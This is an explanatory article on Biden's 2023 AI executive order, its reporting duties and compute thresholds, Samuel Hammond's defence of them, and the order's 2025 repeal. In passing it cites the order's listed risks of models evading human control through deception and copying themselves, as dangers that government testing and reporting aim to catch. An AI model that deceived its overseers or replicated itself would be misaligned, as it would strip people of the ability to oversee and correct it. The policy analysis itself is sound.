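# The Foundation for American Innovation on Biden's AI Executive Order and Its Repeal

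## October 2023: what Biden's AI order required

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14110 on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of artificial intelligence. Most of it instructed federal agencies, on subjects from hiring to health care. Chilson (2024), in *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, counted 136 deliverables and just under 20,000 words, which made it the third-longest executive order on record. One short part, section 4.2, instead required private companies to tell the government about the largest AI models they were training and the largest computing clusters they held. President Donald Trump revoked the whole order on 20 January 2025.

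Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), defended the reporting duties but doubted much of the rest. FAI is a technology think tank based mainly in Washington. It began in Silicon Valley in 2014 as Lincoln Labs and was called the Lincoln Network until April 2023, when the Foundation for American Innovation (2023) announced the present name. It belongs to the technology-minded right. Several of its earlier staff came from the Cato Institute, the Heritage Foundation and the Goldwater Institute, according to InfluenceWatch, a site that profiles advocacy groups. Its donors include the conservative Bradley and Sarah Scaife foundations, but also the Hewlett Foundation and Arnold Ventures. Under what it calls an open voice policy, FAI generally takes no institutional positions and lets its staff disagree in public, so Hammond's views on the order are his own.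 He joined as senior economist, according to *FAI's 2023 Annual Report* (2024), and is now director of AI policy and chief economist.

### Who had to report, and what

Section 4.2(a) of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a model trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels), with at least tens of billions of parameters and uses across many contexts. The model also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's three examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws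 automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model still met the definition if its developer added safeguards to block users from the dangerous abilities.

Companies had to report on three matters, and to keep reporting "on an ongoing basis":

- their current and planned training of such models, including how they protected the training process against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone who steals them can run), and what physical and digital security surrounded them;
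- how the models performed in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail or do harm, and what the company had done in response.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance for the red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to hand over any test results they already had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

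Section 4.2(a) imposed disclosure requirements. It did not require a licence to train a model, and it did not let Commerce block a release because of a bad test result.

### The thresholds

A definition based on dangerous abilities is hard to apply before a model is built, so the order used computing power as a stand-in and told Commerce to update the thresholds regularly. Until Commerce set its own, the duty covered any model that took more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps, usually abbreviated FLOP) to train. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

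The order set a separate threshold for computing clusters, based on speed rather than total operations. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a cluster had to report its location and computing power if it was in a single data centre, had internal network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second for AI training.

A cluster exactly at the reporting limit, running at full speed, would reach the general model threshold in 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real training runs operate well below a machine's theoretical maximum because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At one-third utilisation, the same run would take about 35 days. The biological threshold would take only 1,000 seconds at full speed, or 50 minutes at one-third utilisation. A company could also cross the general model threshold without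 owning a reportable cluster, because a cluster a tenth as fast would reach it in a little under a year at one-third utilisation.

The law firm Morrison Foerster estimated in *The AI Executive Order* that a cluster would reach the limit with around 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That estimate uses Nvidia's headline speed, which assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the multiplications by zero. Without the shortcut, each chip runs at half the speed, and the limit is nearer 100,000 chips. The firm also compared the model threshold with OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, which took 3.14 × 10^23 operations to train, about 1/318 of the threshold. An official said at a briefing that the administration had set the threshold above existing models but expected the next generation to cross it. Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) named OpenAI,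 Microsoft and Google as companies that would have to report.

A fixed threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it. Morrison Foerster expected some to do so, and cited Nvidia, which had designed chips to fall just under the limits in American export controls.

### The Defense Production Act and its critics

A president can impose duties on private companies by executive order only with authority from the Constitution or a statute. Congress had passed no law on frontier AI, so the administration relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) noted that the order cited the Act as a whole rather than a specific provision.

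Lawyers soon settled on section 705, in the Act's Title VII. It lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" as needed to administer the Act, and it expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support national defence. Commerce had long used it to survey particular industries. This power is much milder than Title I, which lets the government put its own contracts ahead of a company's other orders. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, calls Biden's use of the Act "far more modest" than a Title I order would be.

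Republican officials and free-market analysts nonetheless thought the order's use of the Defense Production Act unlawful. Twenty state attorneys general, led by Sean Reyes of Utah, wrote to the Commerce Secretary in February 2024. Reyes argued that the Act lets a president order the production of materials for military defence, but not supervise the development of a new technology. The next month Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology nonprofit, told a House subcommittee that the Act exists to spur production, while the order would if anything discourage it. He added that the Act is an emergency power and there was no emergency, and that lawmaking belongs to Congress, which then had 78 AI bills before it. At the same hearing the subcommittee's chair, Nancy Mace, called this use of the Act "quite frankly, illegal".

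The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a July 2024 legal memorandum, found the arguments about production and emergency "legally dubious". Section 705 supports that view, since it grants a power to gather information and does not require an emergency. Congress has also widened the Act's definition of national defence several times.

The memorandum gave more weight to the word "ongoing." Earlier surveys under section 705 covered an industry at one moment (Commerce had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994), whereas Biden's order set up reporting with no end date. When President George H. W. Bush signed a renewal of the Act in 1992, he objected to peacetime data collection under section 705 as an intrusion on business. A later analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argued that governing frontier models through Title VII exceeded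 the marginal role Congress had intended for it. No one had sued by the time of the July 2024 memorandum, so no judge had considered these arguments.

Chilson also noted that the order never mentioned any risk that domestic industry would fail to supply what national defence needs, which is the Act's concern. Commerce offered that missing argument almost a year later, in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). It reasoned that makers of military aircraft, signals equipment and cybersecurity software were already building AI into their products, so the government needed to know who was developing the strongest models and whether those models were reliable and secure enough for defence work. This argument fits the questions about training plans and security fairly well. It fits less well with tests of whether a model could help a terrorist make a biological weapon, which Commerce justified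 as preparing the defence industry for what adversaries might do with such models.

### Foreign customers of cloud companies

A foreign group can train a large model by renting a cluster from an American cloud company. Subsections 4.2(c) and (d) addressed such rentals under a different law. In a letter to the Speaker of the House, printed with the order in the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden invoked the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and a national emergency, dating from 2015, over malicious cyber activity. The objection that no emergency existed was therefore weaker against these subsections.

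The order required Commerce to propose rules requiring cloud providers to report any foreign person who used their machines to train a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. Each report would have to disclose at least the customer's identity and the training run. Until Commerce set a technical test, the rules would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster above the limit of 10^20 operations per second. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to pass on the same information, verify their foreign customers' identities, and keep records of their names, addresses, means of payment and IP addresses.

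The duty to check the identity of direct foreign customers came from an earlier order, Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed on 19 January 2021, at the end of his first term. Commerce asked for comments on that order in September 2021, and some respondents warned that identity checks would not work because serious hackers know how to get around them. Commerce had not yet put the order into effect when Biden signed his. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the arm of Commerce that runs export controls, then combined the two orders in one proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

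### How far the duties got by the end of 2024

Only the DPA reporting duty took effect, and only through a survey. On 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, the bureau sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. Three days later, the White House said in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) that the government had used the DPA to compel developers to report "vital information, especially AI safety test results". Commerce published little about what it asked, and the Institute for Law & AI could find no further details six months later.

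The proposed rule of 11 September 2024 would have made the survey permanent. Every quarter, companies would have had to notify the bureau of any training run above 10^26 operations or any large cluster they planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent detailed questions, which companies would have had 30 days to answer. A company that had reported once and had nothing new to declare would still have had to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop. Commerce kept the model threshold but changed the one for clusters. Covington's *September 2024 Developments Under President Biden's AI Executive Order* (2024) noted that a cluster's machines no longer had to share a building, so a company could not avoid reporting by splitting a cluster between sites. The proposal also raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second and measured computing power without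 sparsity. It left biological models for a separate survey.

The requirements would have affected very few companies. Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms, and that the paperwork would total 5,000 hours a year. It also said the 10^26 threshold was still above "all or virtually all models in use".

Comments on this rule closed on 11 October 2024. The bureau had published the cloud rule on 29 January, and comments on it closed on 29 April. Commerce had not finalized either rule when Trump revoked the order.

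### The AI Safety Institute

The Department of Commerce announced the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) separately from the order, "at the direction of President Biden". Husch Blackwell's *The US Commerce Department is Creating an AI Safety Agency* dates the announcement to two days after the order. The institute is often described as a creation of the order, but the order's text did not establish it. Section 4.1 told NIST to write guidelines for testing AI and to help provide places to test it, without calling for a new body. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, which named Elizabeth Kelly as the first director, described the institute as supporting the work the order had assigned to Commerce. MeriTalk's *NIST to Launch AI Safety Institute* listed its planned tasks as standards for testing models, standards for authenticating AI-generated content,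 and test environments for researchers.

Section 4.2 required developers to report the results of their own tests but did not require them to let the government test models before release. AISI therefore could not demand access to a model and depended on voluntary agreements. A year after the order, the Department of Commerce reported that AISI had signed agreements with leading AI companies for research, testing and evaluation, gathered a consortium of about 280 members, and completed its first pre-release test of a new advanced model.

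## December 2023 to May 2024: the case Hammond made for the reporting rules

On 6 December 2023, five weeks after Biden signed the order, Hammond defended its reporting rules before a House Oversight subcommittee chaired by Nancy Mace, a Republican. He had proposed similar rules that July in *Developing a National AI Strategy* (Hammond, 2023), a comment to the White House science office. He wanted companies to register large training runs in advance and suggested a threshold of 10^26 operations, the number the order later used. He also wanted an agency to oversee outside safety audits, and thought it might need the power to move sensitive research into secure facilities. The order required much less. FAI posted the comment among its public filings, but Hammond wrote it in the first person and signed it alone.

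### What he told the subcommittee

In his written testimony, *White House Policy on AI*, Hammond (2023) described the order as sprawling, with much to applaud. He liked the faster visas for immigrants with AI skills, the drive to hire AI specialists into government, the chief AI officer for each agency, and the advice to agencies not to ban common AI tools outright. He particularly praised the focus on dual-use foundation models. He wrote that "dual-use" can be a vague term, but that the order's definition covered only fairly large models with specific dangerous abilities.

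In the House Oversight Committee's transcript, *White House Policy on AI* (2024), Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican who favoured a hands-off approach to new technology, asked Hammond whether the order might slow innovation. Hammond agreed that America leads in software because nobody needs permission to build an app, but he called the rules for dual-use models "a reasonable exception to the rule".

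Hammond overstated one requirement. He wrote that the order "requires the adoption of red-teaming and safety evaluations" for the largest models, but it only required companies to report the results of such tests.

### The Defense Production Act

Hammond defended the order's legal basis in one sentence, writing that using the Defense Production Act "may be controversial, but warranted" insofar as these models posed real risks to national security. He said more in "Ninety-five theses on AI" (2024), a list of short claims on the website of the Foundation for American Innovation. He argued that someone could doubt that dangerous AI was close and still find using the Act prudent for its "option value", the value of keeping a choice open. Reporting would let the government find out in time to act if dangerous models were near, at the risk of some wasted paperwork if they were far off.

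Most critics on the right made a legal argument rather than a policy argument like this one. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, testified to the same subcommittee in 2024, at a hearing on "White House Overreach on AI". Like Chilson, he objected that the order turned a production law against innovation. James Czerniawski wrote for Americans for Prosperity (2024), a free-market advocacy group, that the lawmakers of the 1950s never imagined applying the Act to an emerging technology in peacetime. The group's foundation asked the administration which of the Act's powers it was using, waited more than two months without a reply, and sued. The suit sought information and did not ask a court to strike down the reporting duty.

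Ashley Mehra, then a law student at Yale, made the legal case at greater length in *Executive Orders on AI* (2025), a brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. She accepts that the Act lets a president demand information, but she reads that power as limited to the Act's purpose of securing goods and services for national defence, and she notes that AI was not in short supply. She is less convincing when she says the requirements rested on vague concerns about ethics, transparency and algorithmic bias. Those concerns appear in the order's general principles, but the reporting duty applied to dual-use foundation models, which the order defined by dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control.

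Mehra also thinks a president could lawfully require something similar if the order had a concrete link to defence, identified a specific threat and set out measures that met a tangible defence need. She expects courts would defer to a Trump order that made AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries, which is close to Hammond's justification. Their larger disagreement is about effects. Both want the United States to stay ahead of China, but Mehra thinks thresholds and disclosures would slow American developers, while Hammond thinks they would burden developers very little.

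Hammond's position has two weaknesses. The theses defend using the Act partly by citing the "unique affordances" of the Department of Defense, but the order sent the reports to the Department of Commerce. And as Thierer noted, a later president can easily undo an executive order, so the option Hammond valued would last only as long as a president wanted it.

### Compute as a stand-in for danger

Hammond conceded in his testimony that dangerous abilities "do not necessarily correlate" with the computation used in training. He defended the threshold anyway, because more computation had reliably meant better performance among general-purpose models. He cited work on this by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI models. A high threshold would also pick out the few companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people at almost any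 task, and leave other developers alone. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds that regulators like the measure for practical reasons, since they can count computing power, detect it and restrict access to it because so few firms make the chips.

Thierer took the opposite view, arguing that policy should judge the outputs of AI systems rather than the inputs, and that the order treated new services as "guilty until proven innocent". Hammond answers in his theses that rules based on use or risk sound friendlier to markets but often reach much further. Thierer's principle suits harms that a court can put right afterwards, such as an unfair loan decision, but it works poorly for biological weapons, because a rule that applies only after the harm comes too late. "Guilty until proven innocent" also describes a licensing requirement better than a duty to report, which leaves the company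 free to carry on.

Hammond's example of overreach was the European Union's AI Act, which he said imposed "blanket" safety and registration rules on Europe's whole AI sector. He cited *America Cannot Afford to Be like Europe in Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), in which his FAI colleague Luke Hogg used Europe's data protection law as a warning. Hogg pointed to a study of more than four million apps, which found that the law drove about a third of available apps off the market and cut new app launches by half.

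"Blanket" was too strong a word for the AI Act. Hogg wrote that the Act was not a one-size-fits-all policy, and it now has its own compute threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of Biden's. Hogg's article is also in tension with Hammond's testimony. Hogg objects to regulating technologies for what they "could" or "might" do, and the same objection applies to a duty to report on models that might help someone build a weapon.

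### Checking his numbers

Hammond told Congress that the 10^26 threshold was "roughly two orders of magnitude", or a hundred times, above the computation used for GPT-4, then the most powerful model on the market. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, so the threshold was a little under five times higher. Hammond's own July comment had put GPT-4 at about 10^25, a tenfold gap. A hundredfold gap would put GPT-4 at 10^24, less than half the comment's figure of 2.5 × 10^24 for PaLM, a Google model from 2022.

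The mistake made the threshold look more distant than it was. Training computation for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, developers close a fivefold gap in about a year and a hundredfold gap in nearly three.

Hammond was more accurate in forecasting that companies probably would not deploy a model above the threshold "for a year or more". The first such model in the data for Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, 14 months after the testimony. Trump had revoked the order the month before, so no publicly known model above the threshold came out while the reporting duty was in force. But the duty also covered training and plans, and xAI had almost certainly begun training Grok-3 before the repeal.

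Epoch's estimates from mid-2025 show how models compare with the threshold:

| Model | Estimated training operations | Multiple of 10^26 | Epoch's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 0.21 | Low precision |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 0.38 | High precision |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 0.64 | Low precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 1.5 | Speculative |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 4.6 | High precision |

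Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, is a third model with an estimate above the threshold, and in 2026 Epoch still listed it as the largest known training run. The true number of models above the threshold is probably higher, because developers often publish too little for an estimate. Epoch gave no figure for leading models such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In May 2025 it projected about 10 models above 10^26 by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 (with scenarios running from 10 to 80), and more than 200 by 2030. Many of these would come from the same few companies, but a threshold that covers 200 models would no longer be the narrow filter Hammond described.

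### Reasoning time and cheaper training

A developer uses computation once to train a model, and the model uses more each time it answers a question, a process called inference. Newer "reasoning" models perform better partly because they use more computation on each answer, which the order's threshold did not count. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass may require only 10^24, a hundredth of the threshold, in one that reasons at length or tries many answers.

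Epoch ran into the same problem when it compiled its estimates. It normally infers undisclosed training compute from a model's test scores, but it would not do this for o1 and o3 because their extra computation at inference may change how scores relate to training compute. Developers can also use distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce much of a larger one's performance. Increasing a model's size has also improved performance less than the threshold implies. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 had more pretraining than any earlier model but did not perform markedly better in assessments than smaller ones such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

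Large training runs have become routine for the richest companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold in two years, to the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2025. A company with one million H100s could do dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once.

In *NTIA Comment on AI Accountability Policy*, his June comment to a Commerce Department agency, Hammond (2023) predicted that compute thresholds would "eventually cease to be a useful proxy" as training costs fell. He asked for a framework "planned to obsolesce", and in his theses he also calls thresholds a temporary measure.

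It is less clear how a regulator should adjust the threshold in the meantime. In his June comment, Hammond proposed setting it at the computation needed to match GPT-4 on a range of tests and revising it as methods improved, which would lower it over time. Epoch's projections imply that a regulator who wants to watch only a few models would instead have to keep raising it. A higher threshold misses more of the efficient models that reason at length, while a lower one catches many ordinary models. No single figure for training computation solves both problems, which is a good reason to test directly what models can do, as federal evaluators later did.

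This would have weakened the reporting duty less than it would a rule about individual models. Companies with the best reasoning models generally build them on large base models, so Commerce would probably have been in contact with the right companies even if it missed some of their products.

### Whether reporting would entrench the big companies

Hammond argues in his theses that requiring safety tests and disclosures for training runs costing $100 million or more is not regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to keep out rivals. Critics of AI regulation often warn of such capture, but he says these requirements are no meaningful barrier to entry compared with the cost of the computing.

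The figures support him on paperwork. Commerce expected its proposed rule to take 5,000 hours a year across all companies. Even at $200 an hour, that comes to $1 million, or one per cent of a single $100 million training run. Hammond's July comment put GPT-4's training cost above $100 million. A run at the threshold would have been almost five times larger, so at the same price per unit of compute it would have cost nearly $500 million when Biden signed the order.

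Training prices then fell quickly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train, and Epoch roughly estimates that it took more computation than GPT-4. At that price, a run at the threshold would cost around $100 million. The paperwork would still be a small expense for any company that could afford the run.

Commerce's estimate of hours may leave out some costs that Mehra raises, such as specialist compliance staff and delayed product releases. Business still treated the reporting duty as tolerable. In its October 2024 comment on the proposed rule, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) questioned the justification for quarterly reports and recommended annual ones.

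Mehra also describes a subtler form of capture, in which officials who lack expertise come to depend on the companies they oversee for information. A reporting duty might reduce that dependence by giving officials facts that companies could otherwise withhold.

### Foreign cloud customers

Hammond was more cautious in supporting the separate requirement that cloud companies report foreign customers who train very large models. He called it an early form of "KYC for compute", after banks' "know your customer" checks. He wrote that Congress should make sure the requirement stayed within the law, did not become cumbersome, and did not expand beyond its purpose.

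The rule Commerce proposed the next month was already broader than the duty he described, because it added the identity checks from Trump's 2021 order.

Hammond also said at the hearing that China could still use American chips through cloud services "in Singapore and elsewhere", and that the United States had to close this loophole. Five months earlier he had advised against cutting Chinese firms off from American cloud providers, because training on servers in the United States kept them under American jurisdiction and might weaken demand for China's own cloud industry. The two positions are consistent if his concern was servers abroad, but he did not explain this at the hearing.

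### Rules for the government's own use of AI

Most of the order concerned the government's own use of AI, and Hammond's main fear about that part was delay. He expected AI to flood agencies with work even when nobody misused it, and thought they would need AI themselves to keep up. Software agents could file huge numbers of public records requests, and faster drug discovery could send regulators many more medicines to approve.

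He therefore doubted the value of the order's AI governance boards, which would oversee AI within each agency. He testified that the boards might speed adoption by coordinating it, or might spend their time "policing the phantom risks posed by basic machine learning". On the same day he sent the White House budget office a comment on its draft rules for agencies. In *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of AI*, Hammond (2023) observed that AI was becoming hard to separate from ordinary software, so the official definition might soon be out of date. He wanted the office to review periodically whether the framework was working. He also proposed approving common AI services once for the whole government, as the federal programme FedRAMP already does for cloud services.

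Another witness, the Stanford law professor Daniel Ho, gave an example that supports Hammond's worry. He said the draft would let people opt out of AI in favour of human review, but the Postal Service has used AI to read handwritten zip codes since 1965. Letting people opt out of that would mean hiring thousands of employees to read digits.

Hammond's argument was weaker where he called bias and discrimination "phantom" risks. His reason was that they "aren't unique to AI", but a harm can be real without being unique to AI. Rumman Chowdhury, a Harvard fellow whom the Democrats had invited, told the hearing that discrimination by AI systems was already established and that fears about AGI were not well founded. Hammond himself gave an example that supports her side in his June comment, where he partly blamed an automated tax-audit system for the high audit rate among low-income claimants,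 which disproportionately affected Black single mothers. He concluded that more capable AI would make fewer such mistakes.

By the time of the theses his doubts about the agency rules had become opposition. He wrote that additional layers of process and oversight, "such as through Biden's OMB directive", raised the risk of "systemic government failure". (OMB is the budget office.)

In the second group of theses, Hammond called most AI regulation ill-conceived or premature. He argued that Congress should not write a comprehensive statute while AI was still changing, and that states should avoid creating a patchwork of safety rules. He thought older laws were a bigger obstacle to using AI than new ones. Legislators wrote many of the older laws expecting patchy enforcement, and AI could make enforcement nearly total. His comment to the budget office gave the example of a car that reports its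 driver for every rolling stop. He wanted targeted regulation of the most advanced developers combined with "comprehensive deregulation across most sectors".

Even so, with an election approaching, Hammond wrote that it "genuinely isn't obvious" whether Trump or Biden would be better at reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe.

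## November 2024 to July 2025: the repeal and the orders that replaced it

In December 2023, less than two months after Biden signed the order, Donald Trump promised to cancel it. The Republican Party adopted the promise in its platform the following July, calling the order a "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation" and accusing it of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology (Fortune, 2024). The platform did not single out the reporting duty or any other provision.

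Hammond predicted a "day one repeal" of Biden's order. Improve the News Foundation's *Samuel Hammond*, a page collecting his public claims, dates the prediction to 8 November 2024, three days after the election. But in TIME's *What Donald Trump's Win Means For AI*, published the same day, he said it "would not surprise" him if a Trump order kept or even expanded some of the core national security provisions. He also said that most Republicans supported the AI Safety Institute and only fringe voices would close it. Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute told the magazine that Trump's side "almost certainly" saw the AI Safety Institute as inhibiting innovation.

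Hammond had advised the AI policy committee of Project 2025, a policy agenda led by the Heritage Foundation that the Trump campaign did not officially endorse. He said its advisers were clearly focused on artificial general intelligence and catastrophic risks. Transformer also pointed to Elon Musk, who had told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that he would push for a regulator with at least "insight into what these companies are doing". This is close to Hammond's own case for reporting. Others around Trump disagreed, including J.D. Vance, the incoming vice president, who thought the industry's warnings were a ploy to win regulations that would "entrench the tech incumbents".

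### Two orders in four days

Hammond was right about the timing of the repeal. On 20 January 2025, hours into his second term, Trump signed Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. The AI order was 59th on the list, between orders on COVID-19 vaccination and West Bank sanctions. The opening section criticised diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism", but did not mention AI.

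Revoking an order ends its instructions but does not automatically cancel what agencies have already done under them. The law firm Mintz (2025) counted over 60 studies and other documents that agencies had already produced, and called the repeal "to some degree a symbolic first move". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) also asked whether much was left to repeal. It interviewed Alexandr Wang, chief executive of the data company Scale, who found Biden's order too long but strongly agreed with some parts and would not say what in it was harmful.

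On 23 January, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) told Trump's science adviser, special adviser for AI and crypto, and national security adviser to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify anything that conflicted with a new policy of sustaining "America's global AI dominance". Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind the conflicting actions where the law allowed, and grant whatever exemptions they could in the meantime. The three advisers also had 180 days to write an AI action plan, and the White House budget office had 60 days to revise its two memoranda on AI in government.

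People often credit the second order with the repeal, partly because of its wording. Its first section says that it "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives", but the later sections treat Biden's order as already revoked and do not directly cancel anything. Fortune (2025) noted that the order did not name the policies it objected to. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) repeated the mistake in December 2025, when it said Trump had revoked his predecessor's policy "pursuant to" Executive Order 14179. The notes to *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* correctly attribute the revocation to the order of 20 January.

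The reporting duty rested on Biden's order, so it ended when the order was repealed on January 20, 2025, before anyone had reviewed whether it was useful. The rules for agencies stayed in place until the Office of Management and Budget rewrote them.

### What lapsed and what survived

Hammond had taken a position on each of the main parts before the repeal:

| Part of Biden's policy | Hammond's earlier view | Outcome in 2025 |
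|---|---|---|
| Developers' reports on the largest models | Supported | Ended on 20 January |
| Cloud companies' reports on foreign customers | Supported, within limits | Stalled as a proposal |
| Chief AI officers in agencies | Praised | Kept |
| AI governance boards in agencies | Doubted | Kept |
| Budget office rules on agencies' use of AI | Opposed by 2024 | Rewritten in April |

Chris MacKenzie confirmed in *Trump Repeals Biden AI Executive Order* that the repeal ended the requirement for frontier developers to share safety test results with the government. MacKenzie was writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next*, from the same group, says that a general freeze on new regulations paused Commerce's two unfinished proposals, one for permanent quarterly reports and one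 for cloud companies.

Thierer had warned that a later president could easily undo an executive order, and Trump revoked Biden's with a single line in a long list of rescinded orders. The legal authority behind the order's reporting duty, Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, remained in force because it is a statute. Trump could therefore have ordered a new survey of AI developers the next day.

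The cloud rule also kept part of its legal basis. Biden had invoked the 2015 emergency over malicious cyber activity for the rule, and in March 2025 Trump wrote to the Speaker of the House that this emergency "remains in effect". The identity checks on foreign customers came from Trump's order of January 2021, which was not among the 78 items he revoked, so Commerce could still have finished that half of the rule. The other half, reports on foreigners' large training runs, depended on Biden's order.

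On 3 April, ten days after its deadline of 24 March, the budget office replaced Biden's memorandum on agencies' use of AI with M-25-21 and his memorandum on buying AI with M-25-22. The new rules put more weight on rapid adoption and on buying American products, but they kept much of the old structure, including the requirement that each major agency have a chief AI officer and a governance board. Under Biden, the budget office had set extra safeguards for AI that affected people's rights or safety. M-25-21 merged those two categories into one, "high-impact" AI, and still required agencies to test such systems before using them, assess their effects and monitor them afterwards. It dropped the requirement to let people opt out in favour of a human decision, the provision that Daniel Ho had criticised in draft.

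The outcome was nearly the reverse of what Hammond had wanted. The mandatory reports ended immediately, while agencies kept a lighter version of their internal process.

### What FAI's staff said about the repeal

FAI itself does not appear to have issued a statement on the repeal, but Hammond welcomed it. In the Washington Examiner's *Trump reestablishes AI Wild West with executive order*, he said Biden's order had inhibited experimentation and created a "litany of vague and burdensome" rules. This criticism was much harsher than his December 2023 testimony.

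A filing from FAI two months after the repeal makes the change look smaller. In February, the White House science office had asked the public what the action plan should contain, and NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, published 10,068 responses. FAI's response, *Developing an AI Action Plan* (2025), is dated 14 March, a day before the deadline. It is written in the first person and reuses several of Hammond's arguments, including the rolling-stop example and the proposal to approve AI services once for the whole government, so Hammond probably wrote it.

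In the filing, the author asked Trump to "reinstate a modified version" of section 4.2, the part of Biden's order that contained the reporting duty. Companies developing or intending to develop potential dual-use foundation models would again have to disclose information to the government. The author also called for an "AI Operations Center", coordinated by a senior member of the National Security Council staff, to follow frontier models around the clock. The center would receive current information from the companies under section 705.

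To win over a Republican White House, the author separated these proposals from the rest of Biden's agenda. He argued that people wrongly confuse AI safety with "AI ethics", which he said often amounts to making models repeat politically correct views. OpenAI and Anthropic had both recently indicated that their best models were nearly able to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. He wrote that the government needed to track such abilities in the leading models because cheaper computing would later spread them to models that anyone can download.

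### Replacing the compute threshold

The main change was to drop the compute thresholds that Biden's order used to decide which models it covered. The AI Safety Institute and the national laboratories would instead work with industry on benchmarks for dangerous abilities and publish a running record of the best results. A company might have to report only if its model "significantly" improved on that record.

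This would fix the problem that reasoning models and cheaper training had created for the old threshold. It would cover a small model that became dangerous by reasoning for longer, but not a huge, unremarkable one. It would also stop the number of covered models from growing every year just because computers had improved.

But a test based on a model's abilities creates two new problems. First, a company cannot measure those abilities before training the model. It can estimate how much computation the training will take, which is why Biden's order used computing power. Second, the filing kept the order's language about companies "demonstrating an intent to develop" such models, and it is hard to see how a test of finished abilities could apply to an intention.

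The second problem is that the proposal would exempt dangerous models that don't beat the record. Suppose the best model on record answers 60 per cent of a set of hard questions about making pathogens, and one company's new model answers 80 per cent. That company must report. A rival that reaches 80 per cent three months later need not, even if its model is just as dangerous and its security is worse. A threshold set at a fixed level of ability would cover both companies. The author offered improvement on the record only as an example, so the proposal could use a fixed level instead, and a low compute threshold could still trigger the advance notice.

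### Production, cloud access and the agencies

Critics of Biden's order had said that the Defense Production Act exists to increase production. The filing proposed that the administration use it for that too, by invoking Title I to speed up the manufacture of data centre components and Title III to help finance new power generation. Both are stronger interventions in the market than the survey power the critics had attacked.

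His comments on foreign cloud customers concentrated on data centres outside the United States. He said Chinese firms were using restricted chips remotely in third countries and wanted the government to treat such access as an illegal export, as a bill from Representative Michael Lawler proposed. This fits the worry about Singapore that Hammond had raised in Congress. Biden's cloud rule had mainly concerned American providers. The filing also called for more money and staff for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which had two in-house Mandarin speakers by the author's count.

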